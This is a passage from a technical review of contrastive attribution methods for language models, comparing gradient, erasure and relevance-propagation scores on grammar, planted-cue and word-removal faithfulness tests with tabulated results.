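Yin and Neubig define the contrastive versions of gradient norm, gradient-times-input and erasure. Integrated gradients also has a contrastive version, because the method of Sundararajan and colleagues works on any differentiable function, including D, the model's preference for the predicted word over the alternative. Its scores add up to D(x) − D(x′), the change in that preference from the baseline x′ to the prompt x. If the model favours "barking" over "crying" by 1 at the baseline and by 3 after the prompt, the scores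 add up to 2.

Explaining a prediction against one foil takes almost no extra computation. Gradient methods backpropagate from D instead of from a single logit, and each forward pass in erasure already produces both logits.

### Why the other words cancel out

A word's log-probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every word. This amount cancels when we compare two words:

log p(target) − log p(foil) = z(target) − z(foil) = D

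D is therefore the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. If "barking" has a probability of 0.6 and "crying" has 0.2, the ratio is 3 and D is about 1.10, however the model divides the remaining 0.2 among other words. The contrastive scores are also the same whether we explain logits or log-probabilities.

In the earlier two-word example, the contrastive gradients are 3 − 3 = 0 for "from" and 1 − (−1) = 2 for "dog". Unlike the gradients of the log-probability, they don't shrink when the model becomes more confident.

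The cancellation also removes a weakness of explaining one logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. For example, we could add 5 times the first entry of the embedding of "Can" to every logit. The model would make the same predictions, but "Can" might get the highest gradient norm. The difference between two logits would stay the same.

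*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier and a picture containing a soccer ball. The alteration radically changed the heat map for the logit but left the heat map for the probability unchanged. Nobody has altered GPT-2 in this way, and Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary models look as sensible as they do. Still, part of a single logit's gradient may be irrelevant to which word the model prefers.

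The cancellation is lost if software subtracts probabilities instead of logits. Inseq's *Step Functions* documentation lists both options, and Yin and Neubig used logits. Suppose that removing a word lowers the probability of "barking" from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of "crying" from 0.2 to 0.1. The ratio is still 3, so the contrastive erasure score based on logits is zero. The difference in probabilities falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the score based on probabilities is 0.2, although the word had no effect on the choice between the two verbs.

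### When we can subtract two explanations

For gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and erasure, the contrastive score is simply the target's score minus the foil's. Here are some made-up scores for three words in the prompt:

| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" − "crying" | "barking" − "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| dog | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
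| from | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The word "from" has the highest score for every verb but hardly affects either comparison. If these are erasure scores, removing "dog" divides the odds of "barking" over "crying" by e^2.5, or about 12. Subtracting one verb's scores from another's works only on raw, signed scores, so it must come before any rescaling. With integrated gradients, the baseline and steps must also be the same for both verbs.

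The norm of the difference between two gradients can differ from the difference between their norms. Suppose that a token's gradient is (3, 1) for the target and (1, 3) for the foil. Both have an L1 norm of 4, so the difference between the norms is 0. But the difference between the gradients is (2, −2), which has a norm of 4. Subtracting two finished heat maps would therefore hide that the model's choice is sensitive to this token. If the token's embedding is (1, 0), gradient-times-input gives 3 for the target and 1 for the foil, and the contrastive score is 2 whether we subtract these scores or subtract the gradients first.

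Like the ordinary norm, the contrastive norm has no sign, so it stays the same if we swap the target and the foil, while the other three scores change sign.

### Choosing a foil

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) shows why the alternative matters. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Similarly, the word "from" explains why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead of "bark", but not why it predicted "barking" instead of "crying".

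A foil such as "bridge" brings back the original problem because it differs from "barking" in grammar, topic and meaning. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement that the two alternatives have largely similar histories, so that their differences stand out. For next-word prediction, this suggests using a foil that fits the prompt in every respect except the one we want to understand.

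People who ask "why?" rarely name the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 people short stories followed by questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" One group chose the alternative that the questioner probably had in mind. Their choices correlated most strongly with what another group thought could have happened instead (0.82), and less with the alternative closest to the actual event (0.62) or with what people expected before they knew the outcome (0.58). If this carries over to predicted words, the word most similar to the predicted one isn't necessarily the foil a user has in mind. Having a language model guess the foil is also risky, since GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human choice in only 10 of 15 stories.

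The model's second choice is an obvious automatic foil. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared it with two kinds of average over all the alternatives, using image classifiers. They changed pixels in the direction that each explanation suggested:

- Contrasting with the second choice raised the target's probability.
- So did contrasting with an average that gave likelier alternatives more weight.
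- Contrasting with a plain average mainly raised the target's logit, much like using no contrast at all.

A plain average would probably do no better with GPT-2, since most of its 50,000 or so tokens make no sense after "from".

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang) introduces the weighted average, which for most gradient methods is equivalent to explaining the target's probability. Explaining a probability or log-probability is therefore already contrastive, but it compares the target with many words at once. Switching from a plain logit to a log-probability might provide some of the benefit of using a foil.

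### Foils for explaining mistakes

When a model makes a mistake, the natural foil is the word it should have produced. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this approach to study failures of Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They first found the earliest wrong token, with four language models making suggestions and people checking them. They then chose the foil as follows:

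1. Look through the model's ten likeliest tokens for the highest-ranked one that would put the answer back on track.
2. If there isn't one, look through the top ten of a stronger model from the same family.
3. If that fails too, have a person choose.

They also required D to be above 1, so the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as likely as the foil. Differences in numerical precision alone can shift D by up to about 0.5, so explanations of smaller gaps might reflect rounding.

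A user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the smallest Qwen3 model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain why the model chose the comma over "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. It clearly did in a larger model but not in the small one, which suggests that the small model gave too little weight to the instruction.

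Depending on the benchmark, Tan and colleagues excluded 37% to 68% of failures because they couldn't find a suitable foil, meaning a token that would have corrected the answer. A single-token foil is also a poor fit for mistakes that build up over several steps.

The choice among sensible foils seems to matter less. Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the mistake stayed the same. The check was small and didn't include deliberately bad foils.

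A weak attribution method remains weak even with a good foil. For the same pair, a comma and "and", plain gradients gave their highest scores to largely irrelevant words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2 Small chooses between "has" and "have". The contrastive versions of gradient norm, gradient-times-input and erasure gave different explanations, and none identified "report", the noun that determines the verb form.

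### When a foil makes little difference

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) reports that contrastive and plain explanations are often nearly the same for classifiers. With two classes, the scores from the two kinds of explanation had a correlation above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that this is because evidence for one class is also evidence against the other. With five medical professions or eight classes of animal, the correlation was 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2 and 0.88 to 0.99 for RoBERTa. The two kinds of explanation were more alike when the model was more certain.

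For T5, which writes its answer as text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, the correlation was only 0.38 to 0.79. This fits Eberle and colleagues' view that foils are most useful for text generation, where there are many more alternatives.

They also asked people to mark the words that showed a person's profession in short biographies. People marked eight words on average when asked why someone was, say, a surgeon, and four when asked why that person was a surgeon rather than a physician.

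### What clusters of foils reveal

Yin and Neubig also used foils to study GPT-2's decisions in bulk. They reasoned that if GPT-2 uses similar evidence to reject similar words, those words should have similar contrastive explanations. They took the ten most common words from each of eight parts of speech as targets, the 10,000 most common tokens as foils, and 500 Wikipedia sentences for each target. With two methods, gradient norm and gradient-times-input, this made

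2 × 8 × 10 × 10,000 × 500 = 800 million explanations.

For each target, they joined each foil's explanations from all 500 sentences into one long vector, then grouped nearby vectors using the k-means algorithm. The whole process took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors.

Many of the clusters followed grammar or meaning:

| Target | Foils in one cluster | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | Female gender |
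| page | tabs, pages, icons, doors | Plural number |
| go | causes, looks, needs, makes | Singular verb |
| man | fruit, ship, acid, glass | Inanimate |

These groups differed from the foils' nearest neighbours in the embedding table. The neighbours of "she", for example, included "he", "they" and "we". The clusters weren't always coherent. The supposedly inanimate one also contained "mouse" and "fish", and the examples for "his" and "five" were mostly common words such as "the", "to" and "in". Yin and Neubig found no clusters that separated singular from plural pronouns.

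The explanations also showed that male names and pronouns in the prompt helped GPT-2 choose "he" over "she". When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, a name or pronoun of that gender earlier in the text had often influenced the choice.

The subtraction rule limits what the gradient-times-input clusters can show about a particular target. Each vector is the target's scores minus the foil's. The target's scores are the same for every foil, so they shift all the vectors equally and don't affect the distances between them. Unless the scores are rescaled first, k-means would therefore find the same groups using the foils' scores alone, or using any other target on the same sentences. This doesn't apply to the gradient norm, because the norm of a difference is generally not the difference of the norms.

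Yin and Neubig left erasure out because of the computation it requires. However, one forward pass gives the logits of every foil, so 31 passes would be enough to compute erasure scores for all 10,000 foils on a 30-token sentence. Gradient methods normally need a separate backward pass for each foil, so erasure could require less computation with this many foils.

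## Do the highest-ranked words match known grammatical evidence?

We don't know which words GPT-2 used to predict "barking", so we can't check an explanation of that prediction against the right answer. Grammar provides cases where the answer is easier to defend. In "Katherine can't help", only the name indicates that the next word should be "herself" and not "himself". A good explanation of why the model predicted "herself" over "himself" should therefore rank "Katherine" first.

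Yin and Neubig used BLiMP to build a test based on this idea. BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. Yin and Neubig chose sets that cover five kinds of rule and used parsing software to find the earlier word that determines which sentence is grammatical.

| Prompt | Target | Foil | Deciding word |
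|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help | herself | himself | Katherine |
| Amanda was respected by some | waitresses | picture | respected |
| Phillip was lifting this | mouse | mice | this |
| Even these trucks have | often | ever | Even |
| A sketch of lights | doesn't | don't | sketch |

### Mean reciprocal rank

The usual measure for these tests is the mean reciprocal rank. If the deciding word ranks first in one sentence, second in another and fourth in a third, the reciprocals are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.58. If several tokens in a sentence count as evidence, only the highest-ranked one affects the score. The score depends mostly on the top of the ranking, since moving from second place to first adds 0.5 to a sentence's reciprocal rank and moving from tenth to ninth adds about 0.01.

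A score of 0.58 sounds respectable, but random scores did equally well in Yin and Neubig's test on GPT-2, because the prompts were so short. If one of n tokens is correct and every order is equally likely, the expected score is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / n

This is 0.75 for two tokens, 0.52 for four, 0.34 for eight and 0.13 for 30. On one of the sets about subjects and verbs, random scores reached 0.85, roughly what we would expect if half the prompts had one token and half had two. Even a useless method does well on such a set. It helps to calculate how much of the distance from random to perfect a method covers:

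(score − random) / (1 − random)

*NormXLogit* (2024) reused the BLiMP design with a different measure, average precision, which accounts for the ranks of all the correct tokens. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) compared the subject's score for the correct verb form with its score for the incorrect one. Random scores would pass that test half the time, regardless of sentence length.

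### Small gains on short sentences

Yin and Neubig got these mean reciprocal ranks, averaged over the sets:

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Adding a foil improved every method on both models, but without one, the gradient scores were no better than random. On GPT-2 with a foil, gradient-times-input got 14% of the way from random to perfect, and gradient norm only 5%. The best result was 29%, from erasure with a foil on GPT-Neo.

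The scores behind these averages vary widely between rules. On GPT-2, contrastive gradient norm scored 0.75 on sentences like the one about Amanda, compared with 0.38 for random scores. When an adjective separated the determiner from the noun, as in "Phillip liked that smooth horse", contrastive gradient norm scored 0.27, well below the 0.41 for random scores. Contrastive erasure scored 0.68 on those sentences.

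The choice of measure also affects which method ranks first. Yin and Neubig added up the scores that each method gave to the deciding words. Contrastive gradient norm came first on GPT-2, with 0.50 against 0.27 for contrastive erasure. Ferrando and colleagues object that this measure favours gradient norm because gradient norm's scores are never negative. Mean reciprocal rank doesn't have that problem, so it is the better basis for comparing these methods.

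### A repeat that disagrees about one method

In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues ran the contrastive tests on several more models, including GPT-2 Small (124 million learned numbers) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). They dropped two sets with sentences such as "Many people have hidden away", because "many" reveals that the subject is plural just as "people" does. Averaging the published scores over the nine sets that both studies used allows a direct comparison:

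| Study and model | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient-times-input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2023, GPT-2 Small | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 2023, GPT-2 XL | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Erasure and, on the small model, gradient norm scored the same as before. Gradient-times-input fell from clearly above random to random or slightly below.

Yin and Neubig's 2022 study may have used GPT-2 Small, although the paper gives the model's size as 1.5 billion parameters. In seven of the nine sets, the 2023 gradient norm scores for GPT-2 Small are within 0.02 of the 2022 scores, while those for GPT-2 XL are further away in every set. That the study used the small model is only a guess from these scores, and it wouldn't explain why gradient-times-input did worse in 2023 on both sizes.

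Ferrando and colleagues also proposed their own method, ALTI-Logit. The logit is a sum of terms from the model's parts. ALTI-Logit splits each attention term by the position the information came from, then estimates how much of the vector at that position came from each input word. In their example, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. If a word makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its contribution is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. Like the repaired gradient scores, ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalisation as constants. It doesn't trace the feed-forward terms back to earlier words.

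On the nine sets, ALTI-Logit averaged 0.74 for GPT-2 Small and 0.70 for GPT-2 XL. It did better on prompts such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn". For both models, it ranked the earlier mention of the correct name first every time, a perfect score of 1. On GPT-2 Small, erasure and gradient norm each scored about 0.86, but gradient-times-input ranked the correct name close to the bottom and scored 0.11, less than half the random score of 0.25.

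The comparison doesn't include integrated gradients. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) had already tested that method on number and gender agreement, with older language models.

### Natural sentences and newer models

BLiMP sentences come from templates, and many are too short to be much of a challenge. Arras and colleagues instead used nearly 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. In each, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, like "Impressionists" in "A report about the Impressionists has". With these distractors, a method can't succeed just by favouring nouns, or the noun closest to the verb.

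Ferrando and colleagues had used sentences from the same source, but with faulty labels. They took the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, but a sentence with several clauses can have several subjects, and the first may not belong to the verb in question. Arras and colleagues used the subject of that verb instead, which raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

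The error made good methods look worse than they were, but it doesn't seem to have changed their order. Averaged over the four groups of Wikipedia sentences in the 2023 study, gradient norm scored 0.45 on GPT-2 Small, gradient-times-input scored 0.29, and random scored 0.28. With the corrected labels, gradient norm scores 0.55, gradient-times-input 0.35, and random 0.36.

Arras and colleagues explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, and counted only sentences where the model preferred the right one. The six models did so in 92% to 97% of cases. GPT-2 and Llama saw only the text before the verb, about 11 tokens on average. BERT saw the whole sentence, about 30 tokens, which explains its lower random score. These are the mean reciprocal ranks:

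| Model | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient-times-input | LRP, attention weights constant | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.149 | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.637 | 0.705 | – |
| BERT large | 0.149 | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.521 | 0.580 | – |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.360 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.360 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.326 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 |
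| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.326 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 |

Gradient norm was the best method on the smaller BERT model, where it covered 67% of the distance from random to perfect. It covered 30% on GPT-2 Small and 6% on the smaller Llama model, and did worse than random on the larger Llama model. Gradient-times-input was no better than random on GPT-2 Small and slightly better than random on Llama.

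Neither gradient norm nor gradient-times-input is good enough for Llama. On the 1B model, they put the subject among the top two tokens in 28% and 37% of sentences, respectively, compared with 24% for random scores. AttnLRP, the repaired score that also passes credit through the attention weights, did so in 88% and takes about as much compute as the other two methods.

The benchmark leaves out both erasure and integrated gradients, so it can't show whether the costlier methods would have done better on Llama.

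### Why do the studies disagree?

Sentence length accounts for a lot of the difference in raw scores. A score of 0.55 is poor when random scoring gets 0.58 and fairly good when it gets 0.36. But length doesn't explain why gradient-times-input beat gradient norm in 2022 and lost to it on GPT-2 Small in 2023, since those averages come from the same nine sets of sentences.

The type of model also matters. Arras and colleagues used almost the same sentences and the same measure for every model family, but the order of the methods changed from one family to the next. They say they can't yet explain this, because the models are built from similar parts. One possible explanation for gradient norm's changes is the length of the embedding vectors, because a shorter vector going into a normalisation gets a larger gradient. Llama adds no position vector before its first normalisation, so its gradient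 norms might depend more on the particular word than GPT-2's do. Multiplying each norm by the length of the word's embedding would be an easy first check.

But model type can't explain the disagreement about GPT-2 itself. The cause must affect gradient-times-input but not gradient norm or erasure. A good candidate is whether "the input" includes the position vector, because adding it changes the dot product but not the gradient. Ferrando and colleagues use the same symbol for the input and the vector that starts the residual stream, which in GPT-2 includes position. Yin and Neubig refer only to the token's embedding. This difference fits the pattern, but neither paper tests it, and their code could differ in other ways.

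Another candidate is the sign. All three studies sort from the highest score to the lowest, so a subject with a large negative score comes last. Suppose that gradient-times-input always gave the subject the score furthest from zero, but got the sign right only half the time. With 11 tokens, the mean reciprocal rank would be

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/11 = 0.55

The actual result on GPT-2 Small was 0.353. For sign errors alone to explain it, the sign would have to be wrong in about 70% of sentences. That isn't impossible, given how low gradient-times-input ranked "Evelyn", but the scores could also be noisy. Ranking the tokens by absolute value would help settle this, but none of the three studies reports that ranking. The sign probably doesn't explain why the 2022 and 2023 studies disagree, because both appear to have kept it.

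Where the gradient is taken in the model may also matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored attention heads and feed-forward networks instead of input words, and measured how well the highest-scoring parts reproduced the model's behaviour. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, gradient-times-input scored 1.10 to 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients (1.10 to 1.27) and AttnLRP (1.09 to 1.25). On four arithmetic tasks it dropped to 0.14, while integrated gradients stayed between 0.91 and 1.20. So gradient-times-input can work for agreement at internal components even though it works badly at the embeddings. These results don't prove that location is the cause, because the measure is too different from mean reciprocal rank. The arithmetic results are also a reason not to rely on gradient-times-input at internal components.

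Of these explanations, only the effects of sentence length and model family are established, and the reason for the second is unknown.

### Planted cues

A grammar test assumes that the model used the word that grammar points to. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided that assumption by planting the evidence themselves. They worked with text classifiers, not with models that predict the next word. In the simplest version, they

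1. invented two tokens, #0 and #1, that appeared nowhere in the original data,
2. inserted one of them at a random place in a text and set the label to match it, whatever the text said,
3. trained one model on the original data plus these altered examples, and another on the original data alone,
4. checked both models on a test set in which every text contained a planted token,
5. measured how often each attribution method ranked that token first.

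The fourth step makes the test convincing. BERT models trained with the planted tokens got at least 99.7% of the test set right, while models trained without them got 50%, the same as guessing. The other words therefore didn't help predict the labels, so the successful models must have used the planted tokens. In two harder versions, the label depended on two planted tokens appearing together, or on their order.

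The table shows the average share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, across three datasets and three kinds of cue. An LSTM is a recurrent network, the design that transformers replaced. The second baseline is the mask token for BERT and an "unknown word" token for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
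| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT and gradient-times-input was poor, which agrees with the grammar test on the smaller BERT model. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input did better than gradient norm. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. They also found that a method could find a single planted token perfectly but do much worse with two. On long film reviews, gradient-times-input on the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue needed a companion token.

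On BERT, integrated gradients from zero gave the same results as gradient-times-input in all nine cases, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. Normalisation could explain this. If the path scales the whole vector that enters BERT's first normalisation, the normalised vector stays the same along almost all of the path. The gradient at fraction α of the path is then 1/α times the gradient at the real input, for every token. Averaging these gradients multiplies every gradient-times-input score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same for any number of steps.

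Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, applied the planted-cue idea to larger language models. Their prompts contain worked examples of a rule, and all but one also fit a second rule. For instance, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters", but "vvv → vvvvv" fits only the first. A model that answers the next question correctly should have relied on that third example. The researchers added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the key example had the highest total.

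Ye and colleagues tested six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on each task. Erasure did best overall, though they point out that the test favours it, since removing the key example is meant to make the question unanswerable. Among the gradient methods, gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. But the comparison was slightly unfair to integrated gradients, which explained the target alone, while the other three methods compared it with a foil (the answer under the wrong rule). The gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so good results on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

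All four methods did poorly when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote out its reasoning before answering. With ten examples in the prompt, gradient norm ranked the key example in the top two 38% of the time, gradient-times-input 30%, integrated gradients 23% and erasure 17%, compared with 20% for guessing. Erasure gave 82% of its total score to the written reasoning. This probably accurately reflects how the model produced the final token, since the reasoning may already contain the answer by then, but it doesn't help identify which example the model learned from.

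### When the model uses something else

The strongest objection to grammar tests is that a model can get the grammar right by relying on a different word from the one the test expects. In "Many people have", a model could choose the right verb because of "many" rather than the subject, "people". A faithful explanation would then rank "many" first and score worse for it. A method that always ranked the subject first would get a perfect score regardless of which word the model used.

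This can happen even when researchers control the prompt, as with the planted examples. When Ye and colleagues removed the key example, the smallest Gemma model often defaulted to one rule. In one task, the answer was either the letter in a certain position or the odd one out. Without the key example, the model was right 98% of the time if position was the correct rule and 0.5% of the time if it wasn't. So for about half of the questions, the key example made almost no difference to the answer. Erasure ranked it in the top two 58% of the time on this task, compared with 93% on the task of adding or doubling letters, where the model's preference was weaker. Many of erasure's apparent failures on the first task may therefore be correct rankings, because the model didn't need the example.

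Still, there are good reasons to think language models often use the subject to choose a verb. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) found that LSTMs were more accurate at agreement when the subject scored higher than the other words. Ferrando and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL was much more likely to make a mistake when the words that determine the correct answer contributed little. Both results rely on attribution scores, so they can't fully answer an objection to those scores.

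The answer key also probably doesn't explain the gap between methods on Llama. AttnLRP scored 0.814 and gradient norm scored 0.366 on the same predictions. If the model had usually relied on words other than the subject, AttnLRP would have had to favour subjects over the distracting nouns for some reason unrelated to the model.

Intervening in the model is a more direct check. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) runs a model on two prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun, copies the output of individual attention heads from one run to the other, and measures the effect on the verb's logit. Researchers could improve the grammar tests with a simpler version, changing the subject from singular to plural in each sentence and keeping only the sentences where the model's choice of verb changes with it.

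## Do the scores predict how the model reacts when words change?

Grammar tests need an answer key for which words should matter, but the model may have relied on other words. Removal tests avoid this problem by removing the words that an attribution method ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. If the method found the words the model relies on, the prediction should change a lot.

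### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations. Shilpika and colleagues write them as

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k words)

where f is the model's score for its original answer. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model needed the top words. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that those words were nearly enough on their own. Some studies reverse the second measure so that higher is better.

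Suppose a model gives "barking" a probability of 0.60 after "Can you stop the dog from", and a method ranks "dog" and "stop" highest. If removing those two words lowers the probability to 0.05, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.55. If keeping only those two words lowers it to 0.10, sufficiency is the drop of 0.50, which is poor because a smaller drop is better. The prediction depends on both words, but "stop dog" lacks "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing".

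Because the result depends on k, researchers often remove words a few at a time and average the results. A deletion curve starts with the full text and removes the highest-ranked words first, while an insertion curve starts with nothing and adds words in the same order.

These measures use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Shilpika and colleagues also use, tests their sizes. It changes random sets of words, adds up the scores of the changed words, and squares the difference between this sum and the drop in f. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, and changing both lowers f by 2.5, the error is (3 − 2.5)² = 0.25. Gradient norm is not designed to predict this drop, so infidelity is a fair test only of the other three methods.

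### Two objections to removing words

Removing words can leave a prompt that nobody would write, such as "stop dog". As with erasure, the model may then react to the oddness of the prompt as well as to the missing words. This problem is worse for models that predict the next word than for BERT, which was trained on text containing mask tokens.

This matters more because the damage differs between attribution methods, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) show in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They measured how surprising 200 original texts were to a model, and counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if it was more surprising than 99% of them. The table gives the percentage of altered texts that were out-of-distribution. The texts are short film reviews from SST-2, and the model is an instruction-tuned Gemma with about 2 billion parameters.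 The figures are averages over changing the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

| Treatment of the top tokens | Gradient norm (L1) | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9 | 83.8 | 77.4 | 32.8 |
| Replaced by an "unknown" token | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Replaced by a mask token | 94.8 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 93.3 |
| Hidden from attention | 80.9 | 70.6 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
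| Rewritten by a second model | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Deleting the words that gradient-times-input picked produced strange text four times as often as deleting the words that gradient norm picked. News articles showed the same pattern, with rates of 60.3% for gradient-times-input and 11.5% for gradient norm. A deletion test on this model could therefore credit gradient-times-input for drops in the next word's probability that the strange text caused.

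The other objection is that a removal test may repeat what an attribution method already does. If the test removes one word, comprehensiveness is that word's erasure score. Erasure ranks words by this score, so no other method can score higher on the test as long as the test and erasure remove words in the same way. When the test removes several words, interactions between them can let another method score higher, but erasure still has an advantage.

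Huang and Chan likewise write that Value Zeroing, a relative of erasure that zeroes a token's internal vectors, should in theory be the upper limit of performance on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. Their tests counted changed answers instead, which weakens its advantage, but Value Zeroing still had the best average deletion score on a Llama model.

### Rewriting the words instead

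Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh try to answer the first objection by replacing words with other words that fit. One model, the predictor, classifies a text, and a second model, the editor, tries to change the predictor's mind:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the predictor's answer over its second choice.
2. The researchers blank out the top 10% of tokens.
3. The editor sees the text with its gaps and the label of the second choice, and fills the gaps to match that label.
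4. If the predictor's answer doesn't change, the researchers blank out another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

A more faithful method should point the editor to the right places sooner. The researchers trained each editor by blanking out 5% to 50% of the tokens in each text at random and having it restore the original from the gapped text and its label. The three editors were two Pythia models and GPT-J, with 1.4 to 6 billion parameters.

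The predictor was Gemma-2b in two versions, one fine-tuned for each task and the other a general instruction-tuned model. The tasks were short film reviews (SST-2), longer ones (IMDB) and news articles on four topics (AG-News), with 200 texts each. These are the average percentages of tokens blanked out with the smallest editor, so lower is better:

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
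|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient-times-input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model, gradient norm did best on both sets of film reviews with all three editors, and erasure came second. That is a good result for a method that takes one backward pass. On news articles, even the best method did barely better than random.

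The four methods performed almost the same on the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to how people use language models now. Erasure was slightly ahead on SST-2, and gradient-times-input was slightly ahead on IMDB. On AG-News, all four methods did slightly worse than random with this editor.

The averages make the differences look smaller than they are, because a text that never flips counts as 50%. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, the editor changed the answer in 67.5% of texts when it followed gradient norm, 56.5% with erasure, 32.0% with gradient-times-input, 18.5% with integrated gradients and 22.5% with random scores. We can use these rates to work out how much the editor had to rewrite when it succeeded. For gradient norm,

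0.325 × 50 + 0.675 × m = 33.5

so m is about 26%. The same calculation gives about 26% for random scores and 27% for integrated gradients. Gradient norm's advantage over random was therefore that it led to a flip more often, and not that each flip took fewer words.

The two measures can also rank the methods differently. On SST-2 with the instruction-tuned model, erasure needed slightly fewer blanks than gradient norm, but gradient norm flipped more answers (34.5% against 29.5%). In one case, the published numbers are inconsistent. With GPT-J as the editor and the instruction-tuned model on AG-News, random scores flipped 17% of answers. The other 83% should contribute at least 41.5 points to the average, but the reported average is 39.2.

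#### Was the test fair to integrated gradients?

Integrated gradients did no better than random on the fine-tuned model, but the researchers used a zero baseline and only five steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps.

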